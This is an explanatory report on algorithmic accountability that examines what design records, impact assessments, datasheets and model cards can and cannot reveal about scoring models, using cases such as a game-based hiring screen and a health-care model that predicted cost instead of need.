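# Documentation and risk assessment for AI accountability: what they can and cannot reveal about how algorithms behave

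## What is hidden about an algorithm, and what are its makers asked to write down?

Algorithmic accountability is a field of law, policy and research that covers how organisations answer for decisions they make with the help of software. Employers use such software to screen job applicants, and public agencies use it to rate teachers or to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these tools contain a model, which is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and applies to new cases, usually to produce a score. The model is one part of a system that also includes the people who choose the data, the software that delivers the scores and the staff who act on them.

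A person the system turns down sees little beyond the result. Any record of what the makers wanted the model to predict, whose data they used and where they set the pass mark is inside the company, and there may be no such record. Researchers and legislators have proposed two main ways to get this information written down. Documentation is a written record of how developers designed, trained and tested a model or system, and what they meant it for. An impact assessment is a written forecast of the system's effects on people, normally made before the system is used, that includes the measures planned to reduce harm.

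### One hiring tool from start to finish

The American company pymetrics, which changed owners in 2022, sold employers a screening test made of online games. Outsiders know a good deal about the test because the company twice gave researchers access. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined its source code in the summer of 2020 for *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications that the company's models scored between December 2018 and December 2022 for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). The company paid for the first study through a university grant, and four of its employees are co-authors, but the auditors kept control of the findings. The company could not edit or veto the second study.

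Someone must first decide what makes a good employee, a question no computer can answer, and choose something measurable to stand in for it. Practitioners call this measure the target variable. The legal scholar Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), gives sales figures, length of stay and performance-review scores as possible choices, and points out that several may be defensible but produce different results for different demographic groups. At pymetrics, a job analyst asks the employer how it measures performance in the role, and the two agree on which current employees count as high performers. The model then predicts how closely an applicant's way of playing resembles theirs. The employer and the analyst know which measure they used, but the applicant cannot tell whether "high performer" meant the person who sold most or the person the manager rated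 highest.

The choice of target largely determines the training data. Between 50 and 100 high performers play the games, and a sample of other players from the company's database serves as the comparison group. This approach was common. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a survey of 18 vendors by Manish Raghavan and colleagues, found eight that built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees. In the code that Wilson and colleagues audited, each person's play became 64 numbers, or features. The games are meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, trust and planning ability. Data scientists drop players who missed more than two games, pull extreme values back to a limit and fill any blanks with the median, so if a player's connection failed halfway, part of their record consists of median values. They then fit a support vector machine, a method that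 finds a boundary between two groups of examples. Applicants know that they played some games, but not which features counted or whether each one helped or hurt them.

The company then tests for bias. US regulators use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 60% of one group pass and 45% of another, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, and anything under 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule") can draw scrutiny. The company's data scientists run each candidate model on a third set of people, typically more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and gender, and look for the set of features that predicts best with the least disparity. If no model passes, the analyst may go back to the employer and reconsider who counts as a high performer, so the test can change the target. Before release, the data scientist completes a checklist of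 over 100 questions, giving written reasons for any significant departure from the standard process, and a colleague reviews it. Prospective clients may read a technical overview and a description of the fairness tests if they sign a non-disclosure agreement, but applicants get neither document.

The last design decision is where to set the cut-offs. Applicants below the 50th percentile are usually labelled "Not Recommended", those between the 50th and 70th "Recommended", and those above "Highly Recommended", but each client can move the cut-offs, and some prefer five tiers. The recruiter sees the label, which is sometimes colour-coded, and may have had no part in producing it. Because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, Bommasani and colleagues think employers very likely reject "Not Recommended" applicants without further consideration, but they had no data on what hiring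 managers actually did. The vendor therefore holds the scoring records separately from the employer's records of its decisions.

Applicants also don't see that different employers may be using the same model and the same game results to assess them. The company stores each applicant's results for 330 days and scores those results again when the applicant applies elsewhere, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one employer. An applicant scored twice by the same model receives the same score both times, though they might reasonably suppose that the second employer had made a new assessment.

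The two studies suggest that even a full account of how the tool was made would not settle how it behaves. Wilson and colleagues found that the code applied the four-fifths test correctly and that the models took no demographic data as input, and they could not get a biased model past the checks. Across all the later data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, as US guidelines do, 10.62% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a difference too large to put down to chance. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Adverse impact can start an investigation but does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

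Both findings can be right. The test before launch used past players, who are a different group from the people who apply for a particular job in a particular city. This difference is the most likely explanation, but Bommasani and colleagues could not confirm it because they could not see how the company developed its models. Either way, someone with a complete and accurate record of the design would still have had to look at the results.

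### Answering to someone

Handing over information is also different from being accountable for what it shows. Most writers on algorithms now use the definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Bovens, a political scientist who was writing about the European Union. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

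Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some would call a relationship accountable if it includes reporting and debate, even if no penalty is possible. Bovens insists on at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. The word "consequences" is deliberately broad. For example, many ombudsmen cannot fine anyone, but they can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister.

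Transparency, meaning that information is available, is a weaker condition than accountability. Bovens calls it only a prerequisite for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the same view among scholars who apply the framework to algorithms. The vendor of the hiring tool, for example, published its code for adverse-impact testing, but nobody has to read it. The vendor shows its internal manuals only to prospective clients, in confidence, but those clients can ask awkward questions and take their business elsewhere. This confidential arrangement is much less transparent but comes closer to accountability, although only to employers and not to applicants.

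That exclusion is one reason *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside the developer and the regulator, with courts often settling disputes about harm. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) adds a stage after judgement and sanction, in which someone has to change the system. If a firm pays a fine but leaves its model unchanged, it has answered for past harm but has not protected future applicants.

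### The documents and their readers

*Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that record-keeping supports accountability wherever it helps someone give an account to a forum. On this view, almost any record can help, and the intended reader matters at least as much as the format. Six kinds of record recur, and they relate to different stages of a system's life.

A datasheet describes a dataset. The people who assembled the data write it, ideally when they release the data, for developers who may want to train a model on it. They explain why and how they collected the data and what it should not be used for. In the hiring case, a developer would learn from a datasheet that the bias-testing set contains only players who chose to answer a demographic survey. A model card describes a trained model. The model's developer writes the card, which is a few pages long, when releasing the model. It is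 for people deciding whether to adopt the model and covers intended uses, test results and known limits.

System cards are much longer. AI companies publish them with general-purpose models, such as large language models, which customers can use in ways the developer never chose. The cards describe the model's abilities, its risks and the safety tests the company ran. Their readers include customers, researchers and officials.

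The other three also cover how the model is used. The organisation that builds or buys a system writes an impact assessment, usually beforehand, and either publishes it or sends it to a regulator. An AI register lists a government's or company's systems, with a short entry on each. Officials compile it for the public; *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines the Canadian federal government's register. An audit checks a system or its results against a stated standard, generally once there is something to test. The system's owner or an outsider may carry it out for managers, clients, regulators or the public. Kun traces the idea of an audit to studies of housing discrimination, in which two testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord.

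*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) notes that people often confuse audits with impact assessments. An audit examines how a system works and whether its description is accurate. An impact assessment covers the system's consequences for people, which is a wider and vaguer subject. Watkins and colleagues warn that the "impacts" it records are stand-ins for harm. An impact ratio, for example, is easier to record on a form than the effect of months without work on a person, so an institution may end up trying to improve the ratio rather than reduce the harm.

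### From environmental law to algorithms

Impact assessments are much older than the machine-learning systems they now cover. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to report the findings in an environmental impact statement. Courts applied the act to private projects that needed federal money or permits, so companies have written these statements for as long as governments have. Legislators and regulators later extended the method to privacy, human rights, data protection and police technology.

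In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, proposed impact assessments for public agencies' algorithms in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). It was responding to the secrecy in which agencies acquired these tools. The data-analysis company Palantir, for example, had given its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract lapse after reporters revealed it.

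Under the proposal an agency would first publish its definition of an "automated decision system", since everything else depends on what the definition catches. Too broad a definition would cover the spell-checker on a civil servant's computer, and too narrow a one would miss the software that assigns children to schools. Before committing itself to a system, the agency would then:

- disclose the system's purpose, reach and timetable;
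- assess its own plans for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and say how it would deal with them;
- set out how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running;
- take public comments and answer outstanding questions.

Members of the public could then challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court, and try to stop the agency from using the system. The agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

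The right of challenge matters most here because it supplies the forum and the consequences in Bovens's definition. Reisman and colleagues feared that without oversight agencies would treat the assessment as a formality. They contrasted it with the data protection impact assessment in European Union law, which covers companies as well as public bodies but need not be shared with the public and has no built-in review by outside researchers. They also wanted agencies to make vendors waive trade-secret claims over testing and validation results. They conceded that the environmental model had by no means solved environmental degradation, though many credit it with making agencies more alert to environmental values and the public better informed.

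In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst extends impact assessments to private companies. The aims are to make firms consider social effects early enough to reduce them, and to leave a record of decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from. For a hiring tool, the record would cover why the firm chose its target variable, whether it tried others, why it used one training set when another was available, and what a better one would have cost. A court might need those answers years later to decide whether the employer was at fault, but firms now have little reason to write them down. The answers can also partly explain the tool's results.

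The two aims relate differently to Bovens's definition of accountability, which concerns conduct that has already happened. A forecast becomes part of accountability only when somebody with the power to object compares it with what followed. Bovens accepts that the line between judging past conduct and shaping future conduct is thin in practice, since people who expect to face questions tend to behave accordingly. Selbst is less hopeful about the first aim than the second, because the firms that build the systems would also assess them, and those that care only about compliance could complete the assessments without taking them seriously.

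Selbst thinks assessments are most useful when three conditions hold: a project's effects on society are unknown and hard to measure, the people able to estimate them lack sufficient incentive to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. Even then, Selbst sees assessments as a step towards better rules, and accepts that some technologies, such as facial recognition, may need stronger measures immediately. Hiring software comes close to meeting all three conditions. Bommasani and colleagues could count the positions with adverse impact only because the vendor agreed to share its records, and they worry that publishing the count will make other vendors less willing to share theirs.

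## Why would a record of design decisions help explain an algorithm's results?

Selbst's claim that a record of design decisions can partly explain a tool's results rests on earlier work with Solon Barocas, an information scientist. At the time, lawyers and computer scientists who worried about automated decisions mostly wanted explanations of how a finished model turns its inputs into a score. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argued that such explanations were necessary but not sufficient. A description of a model's rules leaves out the reasons for them. To learn those reasons, one has to ask how people built the model and what decisions they made in the process.

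### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Selbst and Barocas think machine learning is distinctive because its models can be inscrutable, nonintuitive or both. They set aside two common complaints, that companies keep their models secret and that most people can't read code. Both are real obstacles, but neither is peculiar to machine learning. A bank manager with no computer can also refuse to say why the bank turned down a loan.

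A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person cannot follow them, even with full access. To follow a model, a person must be able to work out an applicant's score in their head, or at least tell which way it would move if one detail changed. Four mathematical properties make this easier. In a linear model, each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount. In a monotonic model, raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction, though the amount may vary. In a continuous model, a small change in an input never makes the output jump. A model with two or three inputs is also easier to picture than one with hundreds.

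A model is nonintuitive when nobody can give a sensible account of why its rules should work, even if the rules are easy to follow. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could turn this finding into a one-line rule that every applicant would understand, but the reason for it would still be baffling. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing a browser shows that someone makes active choices. That may be right, but people can make up a similar story for almost any pattern.

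Explaining how a model works addresses only its inscrutability. Engineers can build a simpler model, approximate a complex one, or list the factors that counted most in a particular decision. None of these methods shows why those factors should count. Some critics would require models to rely on causes instead of correlations, but Selbst and Barocas doubt that this would help much. A person's behavior can depend on mood, sleep, food and many other things, so its true causes may be as complicated and surprising as any correlation.

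### Where intuition works and where it fails

In practice people judge a model's rules by intuition, and sometimes this works very well. Selbst and Barocas take their main example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Anyone who knows a little about the two illnesses can see that something is wrong. Asthma patients did do better in the data, but this was because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital early, and received faster and more intensive treatment from staff who considered them high-risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld it from asthma patients, whose good results depended on it.

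Suppose the model had instead relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer. Doctors would have no explanation for the link, but they could not simply dismiss it as an error. Selbst and Barocas think such cases matter most, because much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that people would never have thought of.

People can also accept an intuitive explanation too readily. In another well-known case, a model that appeared to tell wolves from huskies was responding to snow in the background of the photographs. This explanation seems complete because wolves tend to live in snowy places, but it would have been just as convincing if the huskies had been the ones in the snow. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal it was and had to look it up.

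Anyone who relies on intuition to judge a model's rules therefore needs a policy for the strange ones. Engineers who inspect models tend to remove obvious mistakes and keep everything else. Some legal scholars would instead forbid a rule that disadvantages a protected group unless someone can make sense of it. Either policy lets people decide whether to keep a rule without learning anything more about it.

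### What an evaluator needs to know

Selbst and Barocas would find out more by having developers write down what they did and why, including the options they rejected. Someone judging a model needs to understand three things:

- the values and constraints that shaped the developers' idea of the problem;
- how those values and constraints affected the way they built the model, and so became part of it;
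- how people use the model's output to reach final decisions.

In lending, what a model is trained to predict depends on the lender's goal. A lender that wants to minimise default will train its model to predict how likely each applicant is to default, while one that wants to maximise profit may predict the expected profit from each applicant. These targets can rank the same people differently. A borrower who is often late, for example, may be a poor risk but a good source of fees. A lender that hopes to reach people whom banks overlook might keep default as its target but pay for unusual kinds of data, because these people have little credit history. Traditional credit-scoring firms tend not to spend that money. If their models predict badly for someone on the margins of society, the firm's limited spending on data may explain the error more than the person's finances do.

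A reader of the finished model's rules would see little of the design decisions behind it, and nothing of how its score is used. One lender might reject everyone with a predicted chance of default above 50%, while a credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use the same prediction to find people in poorly served neighbourhoods who would accept a higher interest rate, a practice one can object to without examining the model.

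Selbst and Barocas then imagine a case in which records could help explain a model that intuition can't. A lender's model uses social-media data and predicts default reliably, but it turns down a disproportionate number of Black applicants. When someone asks what social media has to do with creditworthiness, the engineer can only point to a connection in the data. The records, however, might show that the team tested the model with and without the social-media data and found that including it reduced the racial gap. Or they might show that more obvious measures worked equally well but cost too much to collect. Reducing the gap seems a good reason to use the data, while saving money seems more debatable. Selbst and Barocas say that whoever judges the model, in court or elsewhere, should be able to consider such reasons, though they do not say that either would excuse the lender. They also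 concede that some models will remain puzzling even with a full record.

### A health-care model that predicted cost

A real case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019), which examined a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The extra-care programmes offer people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments, but places are limited because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

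The researchers worked with one large academic hospital and followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they had the model's inputs, scores and target variable, as well as the patients' later medical records. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished the analysis. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, but its target variable was the total cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

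To test for bias, the researchers asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups, a property called calibration. If R is the score, Y is some later outcome and E stands for an average, an unbiased model should satisfy:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. Whether the model passes this test depends on which outcome is used. It came close to passing when the outcome was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. It failed badly when the outcome was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

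The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, a model that predicts spending accurately will underrate Black patients' needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference in spending averaged $1,801 a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other likely causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, discrimination by doctors and patients' mistrust of doctors.

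### What the record would have shown

A design record would have shown that the developers chose to predict cost, and probably a respectable reason for that choice. The programmes existed partly to save money, sicker people generally cost more, and insurance claims already contain cost figures. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used models of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

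A well-informed reader could still have seen the danger in that one entry, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. A description of the model's mechanics would probably have been less useful, because predicting future medical costs from past ones is ordinary, and a reader relying on intuition would have had little reason to question it.

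The record would not have shown the size of the gap, however. The researchers had to compare scores with diagnoses and laboratory results to find it. The record might even have reassured readers, because the developer could truthfully have written that the model did not use race and that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, explain why a developer's own tests tend to miss a fault like this. The test data usually contain the same stand-in measure as the training data, so the tests measure only how well the model predicts the stand-in. Their example is using arrests to represent crime. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, a model can test well by predicting arrests accurately and still be wrong about crime.

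*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests testing a proposed target variable by checking whether it also predicts other, related outcomes. Cost would probably have passed this test, because models that predict cost are also fairly good at finding sick patients overall. To catch the problem, the developers would have had to run the test separately for Black and white patients.

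Obermeyer and colleagues also measured how much the choice of target mattered. Using the hospital's data, they trained three models that differed only in what they predicted, then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
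| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A sensible developer could have defended any of the three targets. Changing the target had only a modest effect on the models' general performance but nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This is strong evidence for Selbst and Barocas's view that a decision made before training can account for much of a model's behaviour. But the researchers had to build the alternative models to learn how much this decision mattered.

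They also looked at what doctors did with the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those likely to be sickest. Someone who read in a record that a doctor would review the scores might have expected the review to correct more of the bias than it did.

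When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the design. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. After the outcome data revealed the problem, the researchers could tell what to change because they knew how the algorithm was designed.

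### Reasons written after the fact

All this assumes that developers know their reasons and record them honestly. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they chose target variables. The interviewees mostly had to use existing data, rather than decide what to measure and then collect suitable data, as measurement textbooks recommend. So they tried one target, looked at the results and often tried another.

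One participant in Guerdan and colleagues' study wanted to predict the complications of diabetes and started with heart disease, but switched to kidney function because heart disease proved hard to predict and kidney function was closely related to the measurements already available as inputs. Another, working on university admissions, proposed to predict whether a student's average grade would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done the same. A document could present either choice as the result of careful reasoning about health or merit. Guerdan and colleagues did not study written records, so they do not estimate how often this happens.

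A design decision may also have no ethical reasoning behind it to record. Drawing on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team, Passi and Barocas found that people negotiated the definition of a problem as they went along and rarely discussed ethics explicitly. If a form demands an ethical justification for a choice that somebody made because the data were handy, whoever fills it in will probably invent one.

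Selbst and Barocas criticise intuition for much the same weakness. They note that the engineer in their lending example could make up a story, perhaps that people with bad credit tend to have friends with bad credit, and that a test based on intuition might accept it. Recording an invented reason doesn't make it more reliable, but some entries are easier to check than others. If a team writes that it tested a model with and without social-media data, there should be two sets of results, which a reviewer can ask for. A bare claim that cost is the best available measure of need gives the reviewer nothing specific to request. A dated log of what the team tried, including failures, is therefore more useful than an essay written at the end.

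The legal scholar Strandburg gives a different reply in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), comparing building a decision tool to making government regulations. A US agency that proposes a regulation must ordinarily publish its data and reasoning, take comments, respond to major criticisms and say why it rejected the alternatives. The law requires reasons because human thinking is hard to inspect and prone to bias, and because people work differently when they know they will have to explain themselves. Nobody expects the reasons to be an accurate account of what went on in the officials' minds.

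Having to explain a decision can improve it, an effect Strandburg calls the "show your work" phenomenon. Explaining a decision tends to expose its gaps and inconsistencies. A group that must agree on an explanation has to discuss it, and people who expect critical readers have an incentive to choose rules they can defend. Deliberate bias also becomes harder to hide. On this view, a record can improve a model even when some of the reasons in it were thought up afterwards.

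Strandburg argues from experience with administrative law and does not test the effect on software developers. A data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues gave a small example that supports the argument. The data scientist had built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. The data scientist then realised that everyone in the data had already looked ill to a doctor, whereas the clinic meant to use the model on all its patients. The team could not solve this problem, which the accuracy figure had not revealed, and dropped the project. A developer who has to write down who is in the data and who the model is for has a better chance of noticing such a mismatch.

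Having to explain design decisions disciplines developers less when no outsider will read the explanation. Strandburg points out that public bodies often buy algorithmic tools from firms under confidentiality agreements, which limit what even the buyer learns about how the firms developed them.

### What the model learned from the choices

Even a sincere record, written at the time, covers only what people decided. Strandburg lists what developers of a decision tool can explain as easily as any ordinary rule: which questions they gave to the model and which they left to people, what the target and inputs are, and how staff should combine the score with other information. They can also describe the training data and test results, but if the model is inscrutable, they can't say how the inputs combine to produce a score. People often find the blind spots in an ordinary regulation by thinking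 up an unusual case and seeing how the rule would treat it, but they can't do this with an inscrutable model.

Selbst and Barocas use the pneumonia model to show what intuition can catch, but a complete record of its data and target would have contained the cause of its error without drawing anyone's attention to it. Strandburg notes that the data scientists and doctors on the project could in principle have foreseen that intensive treatment would make asthma look harmless. They noticed only when they read the rules of a simpler, less accurate model trained on the same data. The neural network they had also trained, which was more accurate but inscrutable, presumably had the same fault, and it may have had others that the simpler model did not share.

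The same design choices can even produce different models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if, with the training data and the model's specification fixed, it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source. Which model it produces is more or less arbitrary, and the models may behave differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates this with deliberately trained sets of models that perform similarly on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. Two lenders could therefore keep identical design records, report the same test results and still treat an unusual applicant differently. Design choices explain even less about the behaviour of general-purpose models, which do many things that nobody designed them to do.

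Developers sometimes learn the effects of a design choice only by watching people use the model. Another of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees led a team that built a tool for schools that scored essays from one to six. The team optimised the model for the accuracy measure most common in the field, and it almost never gave a six. Some students, determined to get full marks, submitted the same essay 30, 40 or even 60 times. The team then switched to a measure that left some chance of a top score. Before the switch, a record naming the original measure would have been accurate, and most experts would have seen nothing wrong with the choice.

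Selbst and Barocas, like Strandburg, don't expect a record of design decisions to be enough by itself. Selbst and Barocas also want an explanation of the model's internal rules, so that readers can use intuition where it helps. Strandburg would add test results, but accepts that some doubt about unusual cases will remain for any inscrutable model. In Strandburg's view, whether a tool is useful enough to justify that doubt is a value judgement for those who set the system's goals, which for a government system ultimately means the public.

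## What do model cards and datasheets tell their readers?

Strandburg wants developers to publish test results alongside their reasons. Such results usually appear in a model card, while a companion document, the datasheet, covers the data. Researchers proposed both formats in 2018, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru worked on both.

### The questions in a datasheet

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for datasets. Their form has about 50 questions in seven sections, which cover a dataset from the decision to create it to its maintenance.

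The opening section, on motivation, covers who made the dataset, who paid for it and what task they had in mind. A reader can use it to judge how much a new task differs from the original one. The composition section is the longest and the most useful for predicting behaviour. In it, the makers state what each record represents, whether the records are a sample of something larger, what is missing, and which groups of people appear in what proportions. A reader can then work out which people a model will have few examples of. The makers also name any label or target attached to each record, which in the hospital case would have been "cost".

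The section on collection covers when and how the makers got the data, whether the people in it consented, and whether anyone checked the facts. It helps a reader decide whether a label means what it appears to mean. An age label, for example, may be an age that someone reported or one that software guessed from a photograph, and a model trained on the guesses will tend to repeat their errors. The section on preprocessing covers what the makers removed or altered. If they kept only how often each word appears in a text, for example, a model can't learn anything from the order of the words.

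In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset list the tasks the data suits and those it should not be used for, which warns readers where a model trained on it may fail or treat people unfairly. The distribution section covers licences and legal restrictions, which have little to do with how a model behaves. The maintenance section covers corrections and new versions, so a developer can check whether a model was trained on a copy with a known error.

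A datasheet's answers can give readers reason to suspect a fault, but they contain no observations of any model. Gebru and colleagues add that a datasheet does not prove what is in the dataset, and that the dataset's creators cannot foresee every use of it.

The researchers tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies and changed the form as a result. Teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the others. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual questions. For instance, the form asks how people gave consent, and others decide whether the collection was lawful. The researchers oppose filling in the form automatically because they want the makers to think about the questions before collecting data, while their plans can still change.

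### The fields of a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections.

| Section | What the developer writes | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | Is this the version whose faults people have reported? |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Did the developer have a job like mine in mind? |
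| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that could affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | For whom, or in what conditions, might it work less well? |
| Metrics | Measures of error, cut-offs, uncertainty | Which mistakes did the developer count? |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Do the test cases resemble mine? |
| Training data | The same details, or a basic outline if the data is confidential | What did the model have few examples of? |
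| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | How often does it go wrong, and for whom? |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | Which harms did the developer foresee? |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups, further tests needed | What has nobody checked? |

Only the quantitative analyses describe how the model behaved. The other eight sections help a reader decide how far to rely on those results.

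Mitchell and colleagues wrote an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, and it reports four kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the same for "not smiling" labels. At the cut-off they chose, all four rates were between 4% and 14%. But the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, which means that many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not.

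People may disagree about which error matters most. The operator of a surveillance system may worry about the suspects it misses, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all four error rates and stating which ones the developer prioritized.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a model gives the right answer for 97% of one group of 900 people and for 77% of another group of 100. It is right about 873 people in the first group and 77 in the second, or 950 out of 1,000, so its developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 95%. Yet the error rate is 23% in the smaller group and 3% in the larger one. The overall figure hides this because it is an average weighted by the size of each group:

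overall accuracy = (0.9 × 97%) + (0.1 × 77%) = 95%

The smaller a group is, the less the model's errors on it affect overall accuracy. If the second group made up only 10 of the 1,000 people, overall accuracy would rise to 96.8%, even though the model would be just as inaccurate for that group.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built an extreme case from the records of about 20,000 people who took the American bar exam in the 1990s. Their model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. It is 93.7% accurate because most candidates pass and few are Black men. Predicting that everyone will pass would be 94.8% accurate, so the model's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

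Separate results for each race and each sex would understate this fault. The model passes all Black women and all men of other races, so the figures for Black candidates and for men would both mix people it fails with people it passes. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for results for combinations of characteristics. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in factory jobs.

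Breaking results down into smaller groups makes each figure less certain. With 100 people in a group, a measured accuracy of 77% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and with 25 people the margin is about 16 points. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for a confidence interval beside each result. Developers also need to know which group each person belongs to, but they may lack that data or have good privacy reasons not to collect it. In the dataset behind the smile card, strangers had judged each person's sex and age from the photograph.

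### Do engineers notice more when they have a datasheet?

Boyd tested this in an experiment reported in a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), and in a separate paper in 2021. Twenty-three machine-learning engineers had to plan a project for a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to find faces in security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. All of them received the brief and 171 photographs, and 11, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

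Boyd had picked the photographs so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. The datasheet stated that the source of the pictures was heavily male and white, and that the people in them might not have consented. The engineers worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. They then answered increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

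Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence that datasheets lead engineers to raise such issues. If the datasheet made no difference, seven or more of the 11 engineers who raised an issue would still have been in the datasheet group about 15% of the time by chance.

The recordings help a little, because four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. One engineer had been joking about how little of the datasheet mattered to the task, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

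However, asking engineers a simple question might work as well as giving them a document. Every engineer without a datasheet had named at least one issue by the end of the interview. The only person who named none had a datasheet but never opened it. The timing may also have mattered, since the sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the police killing of George Floyd kept race and policing in the news. Noticing a problem did not always lead to a sensible remedy. One engineer without a datasheet looked for a way to correct the racial imbalance by darkening the skin in the existing photographs.

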